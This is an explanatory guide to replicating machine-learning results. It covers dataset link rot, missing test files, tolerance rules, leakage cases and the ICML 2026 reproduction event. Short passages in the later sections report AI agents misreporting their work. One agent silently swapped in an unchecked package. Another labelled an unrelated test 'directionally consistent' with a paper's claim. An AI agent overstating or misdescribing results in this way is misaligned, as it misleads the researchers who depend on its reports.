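| Kinetics-700 | July 2019 | 35,000 | 33,567 (95.9%) | 34,056 (97.3%) |

The later count is higher in every row. Deleted videos seldom return, so the difference probably comes from who was downloading and how. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020) mentions that some videos are unavailable in some regions and that YouTube had begun to block mass downloading from a single IP address. A failed download is therefore weak evidence that a video is gone, and the replicator should retry on another day before listing it as lost.

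*MoViNets* puts the loss at about 4% of clips a year, and the survey puts it at about 5%. The survey concludes that researchers cannot compare methods fairly when each method was trained and tested on a different set of remaining clips. AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, also consists of links to YouTube clips and has the same weakness.

How many files disappear depends heavily on who hosts them. *HAPACT* (2026), a dataset of physical impacts in films, takes its clips from Movieclips, a YouTube channel that publishes film scenes. It cites an earlier count in which 0.3% of the channel's videos disappeared over eight months of 2020, roughly a tenth of the Kinetics rate.

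Links to images have decayed faster in some collections. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested were dead. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined the smallest version of CommonPool, a list of images with captions from the DataComp project. Every link had worked in March 2023, but 21.4% (2.7 million) failed in April 2025.

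The largest survey of the problem is Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein's *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023). They checked 24 datasets with more than 270 million links and found over 20% of the content gone.

Some of these files can still be retrieved. In the CommonPool study, 35.4% of the errors were dead links, and in another 19.0% the server refused permission. Some of the refused images opened normally in a browser, so the server had probably recognised the download script and blocked it. The Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had a record of about a fifth of a random sample of 1,000 failed addresses. A refusal may be deliberate, however, and the study treats it as a sign that the site's owner does not consent to automatic copying. That is a reason to ask the owner before working around the block.

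Datasets of social media posts have a similar problem, because Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share large datasets only as lists of tweet IDs. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) covers 147 million tweets about 30 events, collected as people posted them between 2012 and 2016. In May 2016, Zubiaga tried to download the tweets again from their IDs and recovered 81.4%.

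### Whether the losses are random

If files disappeared at random, the remaining ones would be a fair sample and a replicator would mostly lose precision. Zubiaga's results are fairly reassuring. The words and hashtags in the tweets he recovered did not differ detectably from those in the full datasets, although details such as the authors and their follower counts did. But he relied on a significance test, which can miss a real difference.

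Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, took tweets from a public archive that keeps deleted ones and tried to download them again from Twitter in October 2021. Of a random sample from 2020, 61% were still available. The share was 70% for tweets about the iPhone and 15% for tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory, after Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it. On controversial topics, the remaining tweets came from a more left-leaning group of users than the full set did.

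The two studies are compatible, since many of Zubiaga's events were sports finals, storms and other topics that seldom lead to suspensions, and his data are older. Removed tweets bias a dataset when the reason for their removal is related to what the researchers are studying, so the losses would harm a model that detects extremist posts far more than one that identifies a tweet's language.

For web images, the difference is smaller. On average, the lost CommonPool images were slightly larger, contained more faces and matched their captions better than those still available.

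The Kinetics losses also look uneven. When Kinetics-400 came out in 2017, every action had at least 400 clips. By October 2020, according to Smaira and colleagues, the smallest action had 303, a loss of at least 24%, while the dataset as a whole had lost 11%. If clips disappeared at random, an action with 400 clips would lose about 43, and a loss of 97 would be extremely unlikely.

A replicator can make the same comparison, because a list of links usually still gives the label of a lost item. If the 50 broken clips in the invented paper are spread across all categories roughly in proportion to their size, chance is a reasonable explanation. If 30 of them show people playing guitar, the remaining test set has a different mix of categories from the original.

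### How far missing test files can move a score

For test files, simple arithmetic limits the damage. Suppose the authors reported an accuracy $a$ on $N$ test items, and $n$ of those items are still usable. The authors' model got $aN$ items right. At one extreme, it was wrong on all the missing items, and every correct answer is among the usable ones. At the other, it was right on all $N - n$ missing items. Its accuracy on the usable items must therefore lie between these limits:

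$$\frac{aN - (N - n)}{n} \;\le\; a_{\text{usable}} \;\le\; \frac{aN}{n}$$

If the lower limit comes out below 0, it is 0, and if the upper limit comes out above 1, it is 1. For the invented paper, with $a = 0.8$, $N = 1000$ and $n = 950$:

$$\frac{800 - 50}{950} = 78.9\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{800}{950} = 84.2\%$$

The missing clips alone can't explain a replicator's score of 77% on the other 950. The formula assumes that the authors scored all 1,000 clips, but here the limits also cover the case in which their loader skipped the broken ones, because 760 correct out of 950 is 80.0%, which is within the limits.

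The range of possible scores widens quickly as files disappear. A model with a published accuracy of 80% on the Kinetics-400 validation clips could score anywhere from 77.9% to 88.6% on the 18,059 clips left in October 2020. That range is wider than most improvements between one video model and the next.

These are worst cases. If the 50 clips broke at random, the paper's model would have been right on about 40 of them, give or take five, and its accuracy on the other 950 would almost certainly be between 79.4% and 80.6%. This is why it helps to check whether the losses are random. A file with the model's answer for each clip would be better still, because it would give the exact accuracy on the 950.

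Missing files can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose the invented paper reports 80.0% for its own model and 77.0% for an earlier one, a lead of 30 clips out of 1,000. If the new model was right on all 50 missing clips and the old one on none, the old model would lead by 20 on the remaining 950. In the opposite case, the new model would lead by 80. Such extremes are unlikely, but the safest remedy is to run both models on the same 950 clips rather than compare a new score with an old published one.

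### Why training files have no such limit

A missing test clip can change only one answer in the total. A missing training clip affects the model's weights, so it can change the model's answer to any test clip. The only way to find out how many answers would have been different is to train again, because that number can't be calculated from the published score.

Smaira and colleagues trained one video model on different numbers of clips per action from the 2020 edition of Kinetics-700, which gives some idea of how much missing clips reduce accuracy. The model classified 58.1% of the validation clips correctly with 600 training clips per action and 55.7% with 500, so losing a sixth of the clips lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Those losses were spread evenly across the actions, which real losses may not be. Accuracy fell to 48.6% with 200 clips per action and 38.8% with 100, so missing clips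 probably reduce accuracy most for rare categories.

In *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024), the researchers could download less than 90% of the DataComp images, and their models came close to the reference scores but did not reach them. The missing images may have caused the gap, but so may any other difference in the training.

A replicator can estimate how much missing data affects a result by removing more data. If 5% of the training clips are missing, removing another 5% at random and retraining a small model several times shows roughly what such a loss does. This estimates the typical effect rather than the largest possible one, and it is too optimistic if the real losses are concentrated in a few categories.

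### Broken files in well-known benchmarks

GTZAN, a standard collection for teaching programs to recognise musical genres, contains 1,000 tracks of 30 seconds each. Hugging Face's loading code lists one track, jazz number 54, under "corrupted files", presumably so that the program can skip it. Skipping it would leave 999 tracks, but the description in the same code still gives 1,000. TensorFlow's copy also lists 1,000 examples. A third copy, Hugging Face's *GTZAN Music Genre Classification*, has 930 tracks, split into 443 for training, 197 for validation and 290 for testing. GTZAN is known to contain exact duplicates, and whoever prepared this copy may have removed some of them.

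Losing one of GTZAN's 1,000 tracks can change accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Losing 70 matters more, because a score on the smaller copy comes from a different test. A paper that says only "we used GTZAN" does not identify the copy, so a replicator should check the number of tracks and the software used.

CountBench has lost a larger share of its 540 images. It tests whether a model can match a picture to the caption with the right number of objects, from two to ten. Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, tried to replicate the paper that introduced it and found at least 30 of the links dead. They wrote to the original authors, who still had the images but could not send them because their company did not allow it. Mestha and colleagues then added images by hand for dead links and published the fuller set.

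Their scores, however, seem to come from a reduced set of 509 images, because every accuracy in their results corresponds to a whole number of images out of 509, and hardly any fits the full 540. Their best model scored 28.88% (147 correct images), against 27.5% (140) for the same model without extra training. The comparison is fair because both models had the same 509 images, but a lead of seven images is small. On the full benchmark, the best model could score anywhere from 27.2% to 33.0%, depending on how it did on the other 31 images.

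### Asking, repairing, replacing or dropping

Asking the authors is the best option if they answer, since only they can say whether the files ever worked. The CountBench case shows that they may not be free to share the files themselves. A replicator can then ask for information that a licence is unlikely to cover, such as a list of the files the authors' program could read, the checksums or the model's answer for each item. The write-up should say what the authors sent and when, and whether others can get it too.

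The wait is a good time to look for another copy. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) took its Kinetics clips from a public archive that was by then much more complete than YouTube, and released a list of the samples that were still missing. Some networks make copies easier to find by using a dataset's checksum as its address. *ScatSpotter* (2024) explains that the data then remain available as long as one participant keeps a copy, and that the checksum also confirms the copy is right. A copy from any other source needs all the checks again, since its host may have resized the files.

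Repair makes sense when a video file exists but won't open. The first step is to try another decoding program, or the version in use when the paper was written, because the clip may be intact and the newer software stricter. If a clip is cut short, some programs can recover the part that arrived, but this changes the model's input. For example, if only the first six seconds survive and the model receives 16 frames spread over the whole clip, it will get a different set of frames. The replicator should name the program and its version, list the repaired files, and report the score with and without them.

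Finding a missing photo or video at another address restores the original test, provided that someone has confirmed it is the same item. Substituting a different item creates a new test, and its score can't be compared with the published one. *Theia* replaced dead links with further addresses until it had exactly 100,000 intact images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew its 10,000 image-caption pairs from links that still worked. Both methods are reasonable for a new study, but neither would restore an old test set. Smaira and colleagues handled replacement well when they added clips to 123 actions that had fewer than 700, because they published the result as a new edition with the year in its name. Anyone who replaces files should also give the new set its own name and list what changed.

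Dropping missing or broken files is the simplest choice and often the only one left. It is acceptable for a test set as long as the replicator scores every model on the same remaining files. According to Zubiaga, organisers of Twitter competitions do this by evaluating all entrants on the tweets still available at the end. The replicator should report how many files are missing from each category and split, and why. *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, lists what to report in science that uses machine learning, including which samples were excluded and why, how corrupt samples were handled, and the share of missing data in each class.

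Suppose the invented paper's authors don't reply and no program can open the 50 clips. A replicator whose model gets 752 of the other 950 right could report "79.2% on the 950 readable test clips out of 1,000, or 75.2% if the unreadable ones count as errors", along with the 50 file names and the possible accuracy of the authors' own model on the readable clips, 78.9% to 84.2%.

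## Deciding what a failed replication shows

In the invented example, the authors never replied, so the replicator made a best guess from the paper about how to prepare the clips, then trained the full-size model on them. Five training runs averaged 77.0% on the 950 test clips that open, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The paper reports 80.0%. The three-point gap could come from a mistake by the authors, but it could also come from the replicator's code, the data or chance. The replicator should test for these other causes before saying anything about the paper.

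### Six causes and their tests

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | Compare counts and label shares with the paper, then run a baseline that has no settings to tune | The baseline misses its published score too |
| Library versions or hardware | Run one set of weights on the same clips in the old and new software, or on two machines | The answers differ on many clips |
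| Random variation | Repeat the training with other seeds | The published number lies within the spread |
| Replicator's error | Ask a second person to write the doubtful part without seeing the first version | The two versions disagree |
| Undocumented step | Run each plausible reading of the gap, and ask the authors | The score moves by as much as the mismatch |
| Error in the original | Rerun the authors' code, then correct the suspected fault and change nothing else | The rerun gives the published number and the corrected program does not |

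The rows are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Several causes can act at once, so finding one doesn't rule out others. If the old software accounts for half a point of a three-point gap, the other two and a half points still need an explanation.

Software can cause a mismatch even when the replicator doesn't mean to change anything. Some of the packages that Salunkhe and colleagues' agents needed had no prebuilt version for their cluster's processors. On one paper, an agent rebuilt the missing package from source, which keeps the original method. On another, the same agent substituted its own version without checking it, and the grader disqualified the result.

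Random variation is larger in some areas than others. In deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, chance in the training and in the simulated environments can make published comparisons impossible to interpret, according to a 2018 study cited in *RecourseBench* (2026). Anyone replicating a deep reinforcement learning paper should do the repeated runs before looking for bugs.

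A replicator's own error is hard to tell from an undocumented step, because both produce a working program that differs from the original. If two people write the program independently and their results agree with each other but not with the paper, an undocumented step is more likely and an error by either person less likely. Having an AI agent write the second program takes little effort, but two copies of the same agent may well make the same mistake.

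A replicator needs positive evidence to claim that the original contains an error. Failing to find another cause is weak evidence, since the replicator may have overlooked one. The test in the last row provides positive evidence but requires the authors' code. Without the code, a replicator can deliberately add the suspected error to the new program. In the invented example, the authors might have stopped training at the point with the best test score instead of the best validation score. If doing the same raises the replicator's result from 77% to 80%, the error is a plausible explanation, though other changes could have the same effect.

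### Identical, consistent, failed and inconclusive

Four verdicts cover the possible outcomes:

- An *identical* result matches the published number to the last printed digit. It is a reasonable expectation only when the replicator reruns the authors' code with their weights, or with their seed and software.
- A *consistent* result differs from the published number by no more than a tolerance that the replicator fixed beforehand.
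- A *failed* replication lies outside the tolerance, and the replicator has tested the causes on the replicating side and found none large enough to explain the difference.
- An *inconclusive* replication lies outside the tolerance while at least one untested cause could still explain it, or it produced no number at all.

Many studies classify replication attempts only as successes or failures and count inconclusive ones as failures, as Gundersen and colleagues did with the five papers for which they completed nothing.

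Fixed tolerances, such as Raff's 10%, are easy to apply but ignore how much a method's score varies between runs. The replicator's own runs provide a better yardstick. Suppose the authors published a single run, and the replicator has made $m$ runs with standard deviation $s$. If both teams did the same thing, the difference between the published score and the replicator's average should, 95% of the time, be smaller than

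$$t \cdot s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}}$$

where $t$ is a multiplier from a standard statistical table (Student's t, with $m-1$ degrees of freedom). It is large when there are few runs, because a standard deviation estimated from two or three numbers is unreliable. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the tolerance comes to:

| Runs by the replicator | Multiplier $t$ | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±9.3 points |
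| 3 | 4.30 | ±3.0 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±1.8 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±1.4 points |

The replicator can commit to this rule before the first run, although the tolerance can only be calculated once the runs are finished. If the paper reports the average of five runs, the term under the root becomes $1/5 + 1/m$, and five runs by the replicator give a tolerance of ±1.1. The tolerance needs no allowance for the limited size of the test set if both teams used the same clips. Drawing a new test set of 1,000 clips would by itself shift an accuracy of 80% by about 1.3 points either way.

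In the table, fewer runs give a wider tolerance, so a replicator who does less work can more easily call the result consistent. With two runs, even 71% would count as consistent with the invented paper's 80.0%. The tolerance should therefore also be smaller than the effect that the paper claims, and if the replicator cannot get it that small, the result is inconclusive. If the paper claims a three-point lead over an earlier model, three runs are too few and five are enough.

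A paper's reported number and its conclusion need to be judged separately. In the invented paper, the earlier model scores 77.0%, the same score the replicator now gets for the new model. The new model may still beat the earlier one when both are trained on the rebuilt data.

### The verdict on the invented paper

Judging by the replicator's five runs, chance could explain a published score of up to 78.8%, which is 1.8 points above their average. The paper reports 80.0% on all 1,000 clips, but its accuracy on the 950 readable ones could be as low as 78.9% if the original model got all 50 unreadable clips right. Even in that case, chance and the unreadable files together don't quite explain the gap.

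Publishing the best of several runs would not close the gap either. A method that averages 77.0% with this spread would typically reach about 78.1% in the best of 20 runs.

Different preprocessing could close the 1.9-point gap between 77.0% and the lower limit of 78.9%. The replicator tried 64 pipelines with a small model, which scored from 74.0% to 79.5%, but has tried only one of them with the full-size model. How the program picks its 16 frames changed the small model's score by 2.4 points on average, which is more than the gap. A wrong guess about the frames could account for the whole difference, and so could a mistake by the authors.

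The verdict is "inconclusive". A useful write-up gives the replication's accuracy on the 950 readable clips (77.0% over five runs, standard deviation 0.6), the range for the authors' model on the same clips (78.9% to 84.2%), and the 5.5-point range from preprocessing choices that the paper leaves open. It should also describe what evidence would settle the question. If the replicator got 80% using the authors' script, the result would be consistent with the paper. If the replicator trained the full-size model with several other pipelines, chosen in advance, and all of them stayed well below 78.9%, "failed" would be a fair description. The 50 unreadable clips matter less, because nothing learned about them could bring the result within tolerance.

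### Errors that only the code showed

The invented paper's missing script might contain a harmless detail or a serious error. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, a draft by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2021), shows how much the possibility of a serious error matters. They searched for recent papers on predicting civil wars and found 124. Of these, 15 made such predictions and tested them on separate data, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data.

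Four of the 12 papers contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed machine-learning models, such as combinations of many decision trees, were better than logistic regression, the decades-old standard. All four had appeared in leading journals. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by reading the code, since they were not apparent from the papers' text.

Muchlinski and colleagues filled in the missing values of the training and test data together, so the filled-in test values carried patterns from the training data. The error was severe because more than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, which the paper did not mention. It remained even after other researchers had published two critiques and the team had revised its code in response.

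The error then spread when Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, trained and tested their models on a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in. Their results seemed to independently support the original finding. Wang had even set out to expose errors in an earlier version of Muchlinski's materials.

The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, gave its models every variable in a standard dataset except the one to be predicted. Some of those variables were other datasets' records of civil wars, so the inputs nearly contained the answer.

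Rerunning the original code would not have revealed these errors. When Kapoor and Narayanan ran it on the original data, they got almost the reported numbers for three of the papers. For Muchlinski's, the numbers sometimes differed substantially, but the models ranked in the same order. The published version of their study, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), reports that after they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three cases. In Wang's, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.0 (perfect). For Kaufman's data, no model beat a rule that predicts the same outcome as the year before.

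If these authors had kept their code private, a careful replicator would have filled in missing values in the training and test data separately, found no advantage for machine learning, and faced the same puzzle as the replicator of the invented paper. The verdict would probably again have been "inconclusive", and the published claim would have stood.

Four errors in 12 papers is a minimum, because Kapoor and Narayanan mostly ran code only where their reading had raised a suspicion. They also looked at one small field, so the proportion is weak evidence about other fields. But their 2023 paper lists 22 reviews from 17 fields that found leakage in 294 papers, and by May 2024 the list on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews and 648 papers. Most of the reviews in the 2023 list checked only the papers'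 text, a method that would have missed all four civil-war errors.

The 12 civil-war papers also show why judging a replication requires a measure of uncertainty, which nine of them did not report. Blair and Sambanis reported a score of 0.85 for their model, but their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any model it had been compared with. With so few cases, a wide range of replication scores would have been consistent with the published one.

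Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. By that definition, a paper with buggy code is irreproducible even if the code reruns. They add on the project page that a failure means the evidence falls short or the claim holds in fewer circumstances than originally claimed, not that the claim is false. Some machine-learning model may well predict civil wars better than logistic regression, but these four papers do not show it.

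Released code can leave out much of what produced a paper's results. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their repositories. The agent obtained code for 87 papers, but only 8% of the 100 had code it could find for every result it traced. It also reported 609 discrepancies, mainly incomplete code and places where the code and paper disagreed. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and rejected only 1.7% as incorrect, so the findings are mostly sound. However, the audit did not replicate the experiments, so few of the findings show whether a result would change.

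### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions

Hugging Face's event in July and August 2026 was the largest attempt so far to replicate a conference's papers. Participants sent their coding agents after particular claims and published a "logbook" of what each agent ran and found. According to Abid, they produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about three per paper:

| Outcome | Share of the 2,226 papers |
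|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All claims verified (266 papers) | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams (242 papers) | 11% |

A paper can appear in several rows. Since 51% and 23% add up to 74%, at least 26% of the papers ended with no claim verified or falsified. The share is probably higher because the two groups overlap. Many of these cases stayed open because artifacts were missing or the tests were too small in scale.

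Neither the 51% nor the 23% is a replication rate for the conference, because participants picked their own papers and had reason to prefer those that looked feasible. Verifying one claim is also a lenient standard for a paper that makes five or six.

Hugging Face explains that its Logbook Judge, a language model, gave two points for each claim that a logbook fully reproduced or fully refuted, one for a reproduction at "toy" scale, and none otherwise. Scoring full reproductions and full refutations equally was sensible because it removed any reason to favour agreement with the paper. But an honest "inconclusive" scored nothing, which rewarded participants for reaching a firm verdict even when the evidence did not support one.

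Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for the agents, required them to attempt a replication even when no code, data or weights were available. An agent could replace a commercial language model with a similar open one and still earn full points, as long as the model was not itself the subject of the research. This kept costs down, but a refutation obtained this way may be due to the replacement model.

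Salunkhe and colleagues note that the judge had instructions not to trust the self-assessment in a logbook, and that the organisers rechecked every claimed refutation. These precautions were necessary because the judge could assess only the evidence in a logbook. The public leaderboard shows no later corrections because the organisers froze all its verdicts on 2 August.

In a forum thread started by ProCreations, the participant in second place, someone replied with a recount of the public data. They had found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of ProCreations's 267 refutations, 142 contradicted another participant's verified result for the same claim.

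One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a quantity α, which could be as large as 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested α = 2/3 on networks of 60 different widths and found that the statement was false. Another agent tested four smaller values at three widths and found that it held. That agent also tried 0.66, where the statement seemed to fail, but attributed this to slow convergence. The judge was right about both logbooks, since each contained what it was said to contain. But only the test at 2/3 covered the case where the statement is false. According to the reply, the verdict therefore describes the logbook rather than the paper.

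A claim can also be called "falsified" without being tested in a new experiment. *Falsification logbook* reports refuting all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning in language models, but its agent didn't run any models. The agent recalculated figures from the paper's own tables and found, for instance, that a drop given as 45% was about 35%. That inconsistency is real and should be corrected, but the models' scores still drop, and nobody has tested whether a new experiment would give the same scores.

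At the other extreme, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* examines a paper about training language models against a lie detector. The agent gave five maths problems to a commercial model it had not trained. The model solved two, and the agent called the result "directionally consistent" with the paper at toy scale. The experiment had nothing to do with the paper's claim, so the agent should have labelled the result "inconclusive".

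The event did uncover real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem, a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and a score distorted by the filler symbols that programs add to make texts equally long. In another case, counterexamples appeared only when the experiment ran longer than some tests had allowed. Some of the authors the organisers contacted confirmed the findings and began corrections.

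A second review of the same conference covered fewer papers, put more effort into each, and had much worse results. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that SAI, co-founded by a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026 and completed 105 replications. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those 105 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. Huxiu presents this as over nine in ten top papers failing verification.

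That reading confuses inconclusive replications with those that contradict the paper. Huxiu's list of causes includes code that would not run, missing files, broken software and public models that had gone offline, as well as results that contradicted the paper. Most of these causes make a replication inconclusive. Full replications are also expensive, with a median cost of about $8,900 per paper and costs above $100,000 for 17 papers. Few volunteers could pay that, which helps to explain why so many claims in Hugging Face's event remained open.

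### What happens to a doubtful score

Nobody withdraws a paper because a replication was inconclusive, so the 80.0% stays in the literature. The next team working on video classification has to compare its model with that result, either by copying the number or by running the older model itself, and both options cause problems.

*Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), which concerns machine learning on databases of linked tables, describes copying scores from earlier papers as the usual practice in its field and acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same team did so. The maintainers of the field's main benchmark, a software package, have corrected its data over time. Scores from different versions of the package therefore come from different data, and a table that compares them doesn't show which method is better, even if every score is correct.

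A paper can also copy results without recording where they came from. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research that builds on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of rare categories. One paper took its baseline numbers from an earlier one. Another mentioned that it used the same datasets as an earlier paper, but not that it had copied the results. Of 57 papers that compare a new method with SMOTE, 13 give only plots, averages or ranks, not both methods' scores on each dataset. Anyone replicating those 13 has no exact scores to compare against, so the main claim can't be refuted from what they published.

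Running the older model again avoids these problems, but the new run may understate how well that model can perform. As *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021) points out, researchers have a strong incentive to tune their own model carefully and little incentive to do the same for its competitors. Missing code makes this worse, because a team that has to rebuild a competitor's model from its description may get a weaker version without noticing. Shared reimplementations can carry the same risk. *RecourseBench* finds that two existing collections have no systematic check that their versions give the originally reported results.

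*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compared baseline scores across papers on machine learning for networks such as molecules. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline scored significantly worse than another paper had already reported for the same method. This overstates the problem, because a paper with many baselines needs only one low score to count. Among individual results, the share was at most 29.6%, on the worst dataset. Some of the better scores may be due to luck or leakage, in which case the worse score is more accurate.

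The project also calculates how much of a method's distance from the record disappears when the better value replaces the reported one:

$$\frac{|\text{reported score} - \text{better published score}|}{|\text{reported score} - \text{record}|}$$

Suppose the invented paper reports a record 80.0%, against 77.0% for an earlier model, but another team had already got 78.5% from that earlier model. The paper's baseline is 1.5 points below the other team's result, so half of the three-point lead (1.5 / 3.0) would be due to a weak baseline.

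Other fields show the same pattern. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 understated how well the standard methods perform. It also cites a team that re-examined seven papers on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. The improvements disappeared because the papers' scores for the models before this training were far below those already published.

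Simple baselines are a useful check because they can be run without the missing code. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) used software to build them for 36 tasks, and on 12 of these they equalled or beat the published deep-learning method. It also cites an earlier study of recommender systems in which simple rules could often beat six of the seven neural models that the researchers had managed to reproduce. It isn't known how the models they couldn't reproduce would have done.

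The same selection affects replication studies in general. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, most tests of AI agents as replicators include only papers whose code is public and runs. One of them, CORE-Bench, excludes other papers on the grounds that irreproducible papers are not needed. This tests an agent's skill cleanly, but the resulting success rate does not describe the literature. If Gundersen and colleagues had made the same choice, the share of papers they replicated at least in part would have risen from 50% to 86%.

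Leaving out papers without code also directs the criticism at the wrong people. The four civil-war papers with leakage could be corrected because their authors had shared everything, while the three without complete code or data were not checked. Kapoor and Narayanan's draft included those three, and listed 13 of the 15 papers as having an error, incomplete materials or no measure of uncertainty. The published version starts from the 12 papers with complete code and data, so someone who reads only that version would not learn that the other three exist.

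## Releasing code and data that others can run

The replication of the invented paper was inconclusive because the authors left one script unpublished. Authors can often prevent this by releasing files they already have, provided that a stranger can run them.

*ReproBridge* measured how much a better release helps. An AI agent reworked the public repositories of 36 papers from ICML 2026 by repairing the code, writing installation instructions, adding a command for each experiment and explaining its choices in a guide. New agents then tried to replicate 1,029 results, either from the original repositories or from the reworked ones. The average success rate was 76.4% with the originals and 92.6% with the reworked versions. People had already replicated all of these results, so the test shows the benefit of reworking a repository when nothing essential is missing. For another 186 results, people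 had been unable to run the experiment because of missing files, software problems or faulty code.

*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a user study in computational social science, found a similar pattern for human users. Methods from curated repositories ran more reliably, while outdated code and missing files in uncurated repositories often kept participants from finishing within the session.

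### What to release first

An author with little time should first release whatever is slowest to rebuild and easiest to get wrong without noticing. For most papers, that is the script that turns the raw data into model input. The script should start from the publicly downloadable files and produce the files the data loader opens, with no manual steps.

One of the ICML papers used TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, but its repository had no script to sort the validation images by label. The data loader gave all 10,000 images the same label and raised no error. An agent using the original repository got a loss of 8.898, compared with 2.303 in the paper. Guessing evenly among 200 categories would give ln 200, or about 5.3, so the model seemed to do worse than chance. After *ReproBridge* added the sorting script, the loss was 2.288.

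Wolter and Veeramacheneni recommend focusing automated tests on preprocessing, because the code that trains a network comes largely from well-tested libraries and is too slow to test often. For the invented paper, a test could run the script on three short clips and check that it produces exactly the expected frames.

The processed dataset comes next, since it lets a replicator skip preprocessing. In the invented paper, 16 colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels take up 2.4 megabytes uncompressed, so the 9,412 training clips and 1,000 test clips need about 25 gigabytes. If that is too much to host, the authors can instead publish features, the numbers that a pretrained network calculates from each clip. At 768 numbers per clip, the features take up about 32 megabytes, but a replicator can then train only the layers that come after that network. Neither replaces the script, because some leakage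 can be detected only from the preprocessing code. The civil-war researchers inherited leakage of this kind when they reused a dataset with filled-in values.

A release should include the data split as a list of item identifiers, which takes a few kilobytes. A seed and the phrase "random 80/20 split" are not enough, because the same seed can produce a different split if the library version or file order changes.

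The evaluation code should accept a file of predictions and return the published score, so that others can check the scoring without running the model. This code also determines how to treat items that will not open.

Authors should publish the exact configuration behind each table, ideally as one command per reported number, with its settings, seeds and rule for combining outputs. In one of the papers that *ReproBridge* examined, neither the text nor the code showed how to combine four distances into one number. An agent added them up and reported 60, while the paper had reported their average, 15. In another, the released batch size and learning rate were wrong, and the right ones were in a different revision of the repository. When a paper and its code differ, the authors can check which version produced the reported number and correct the other.

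Weights, predictions and logs come last because a replicator can do without them, although they are the least work to share. A file with the invented model's 1,000 answers would be smaller than a photo, and it would let a replicator check the accuracy on the 950 readable clips. It could not prove that the model in the paper produced those answers, so the weights are worth releasing too. *OpenML* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that fixes the splits for each task and recalculates the scores on its server from the predictions that users upload. Most of its datasets are tables, so it would be of limited use for video.

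Authors who have no time to tidy their code and files should publish them as they are. In a smaller *ReproBridge* test with 287 results, agents succeeded on 73.9% when they started from the original repositories. They succeeded on 81.2% when they also received the working folder from an earlier agent's attempt, which held code, scripts and logs but no guide, and on 93.0% with the full reworked release. Removing the repaired code from that release lowered the success rate by 5.2 percentage points, removing the software setup by 4.5, the guide by 3.8 and the experiment commands by 3.1. The team ran this test only once, and these four drops are too close together to rank.

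### A manifest and a table of counts

A manifest lists every file in the dataset, including the ones that the authors left out. Here are four rows of one for the invented paper, with invented values and shortened checksums:

| File | Size (bytes) | Checksum | Length | Split | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| train/guitar_0017.mp4 | 1,284,336 | 9f2c…41ab | 10.0 s | Training | Yes |
| train/guitar_0018.mp4 | 163,902 | 03de…7c15 | 1.4 s | None: under two seconds | Yes |
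| train/guitar_0052.mp4 | 1,284,336 | 9f2c…41ab | 10.0 s | None: duplicate of 0017 | Yes |
| test/guitar_0412.mp4 | 48,211 | c77a…e90d | Unknown | Test | No |

The last column would have spared the replicator much of the trouble with the 50 broken clips. A "no" means the clip also failed for the authors, so the replicator need not look for a better copy and only has to find out how the evaluation script counted it. A "yes" next to a checksum that differs from the replicator's means an intact version once existed and is worth asking for.

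A second, much shorter table gives the number of items left after each step:

| Step (invented) | Training clips | Test clips |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset as downloaded | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Remove training clips under two seconds | 9,530 | 1,000 |
| Remove exact duplicates from training | 9,412 | 1,000 |
| Clips that decode to the end | 9,412 | 950 |

The replicator had only the figure 9,412 to work from and had to find these filters by trial and error. The script can print the counts as it runs, which takes a few lines of code and keeps the table up to date.

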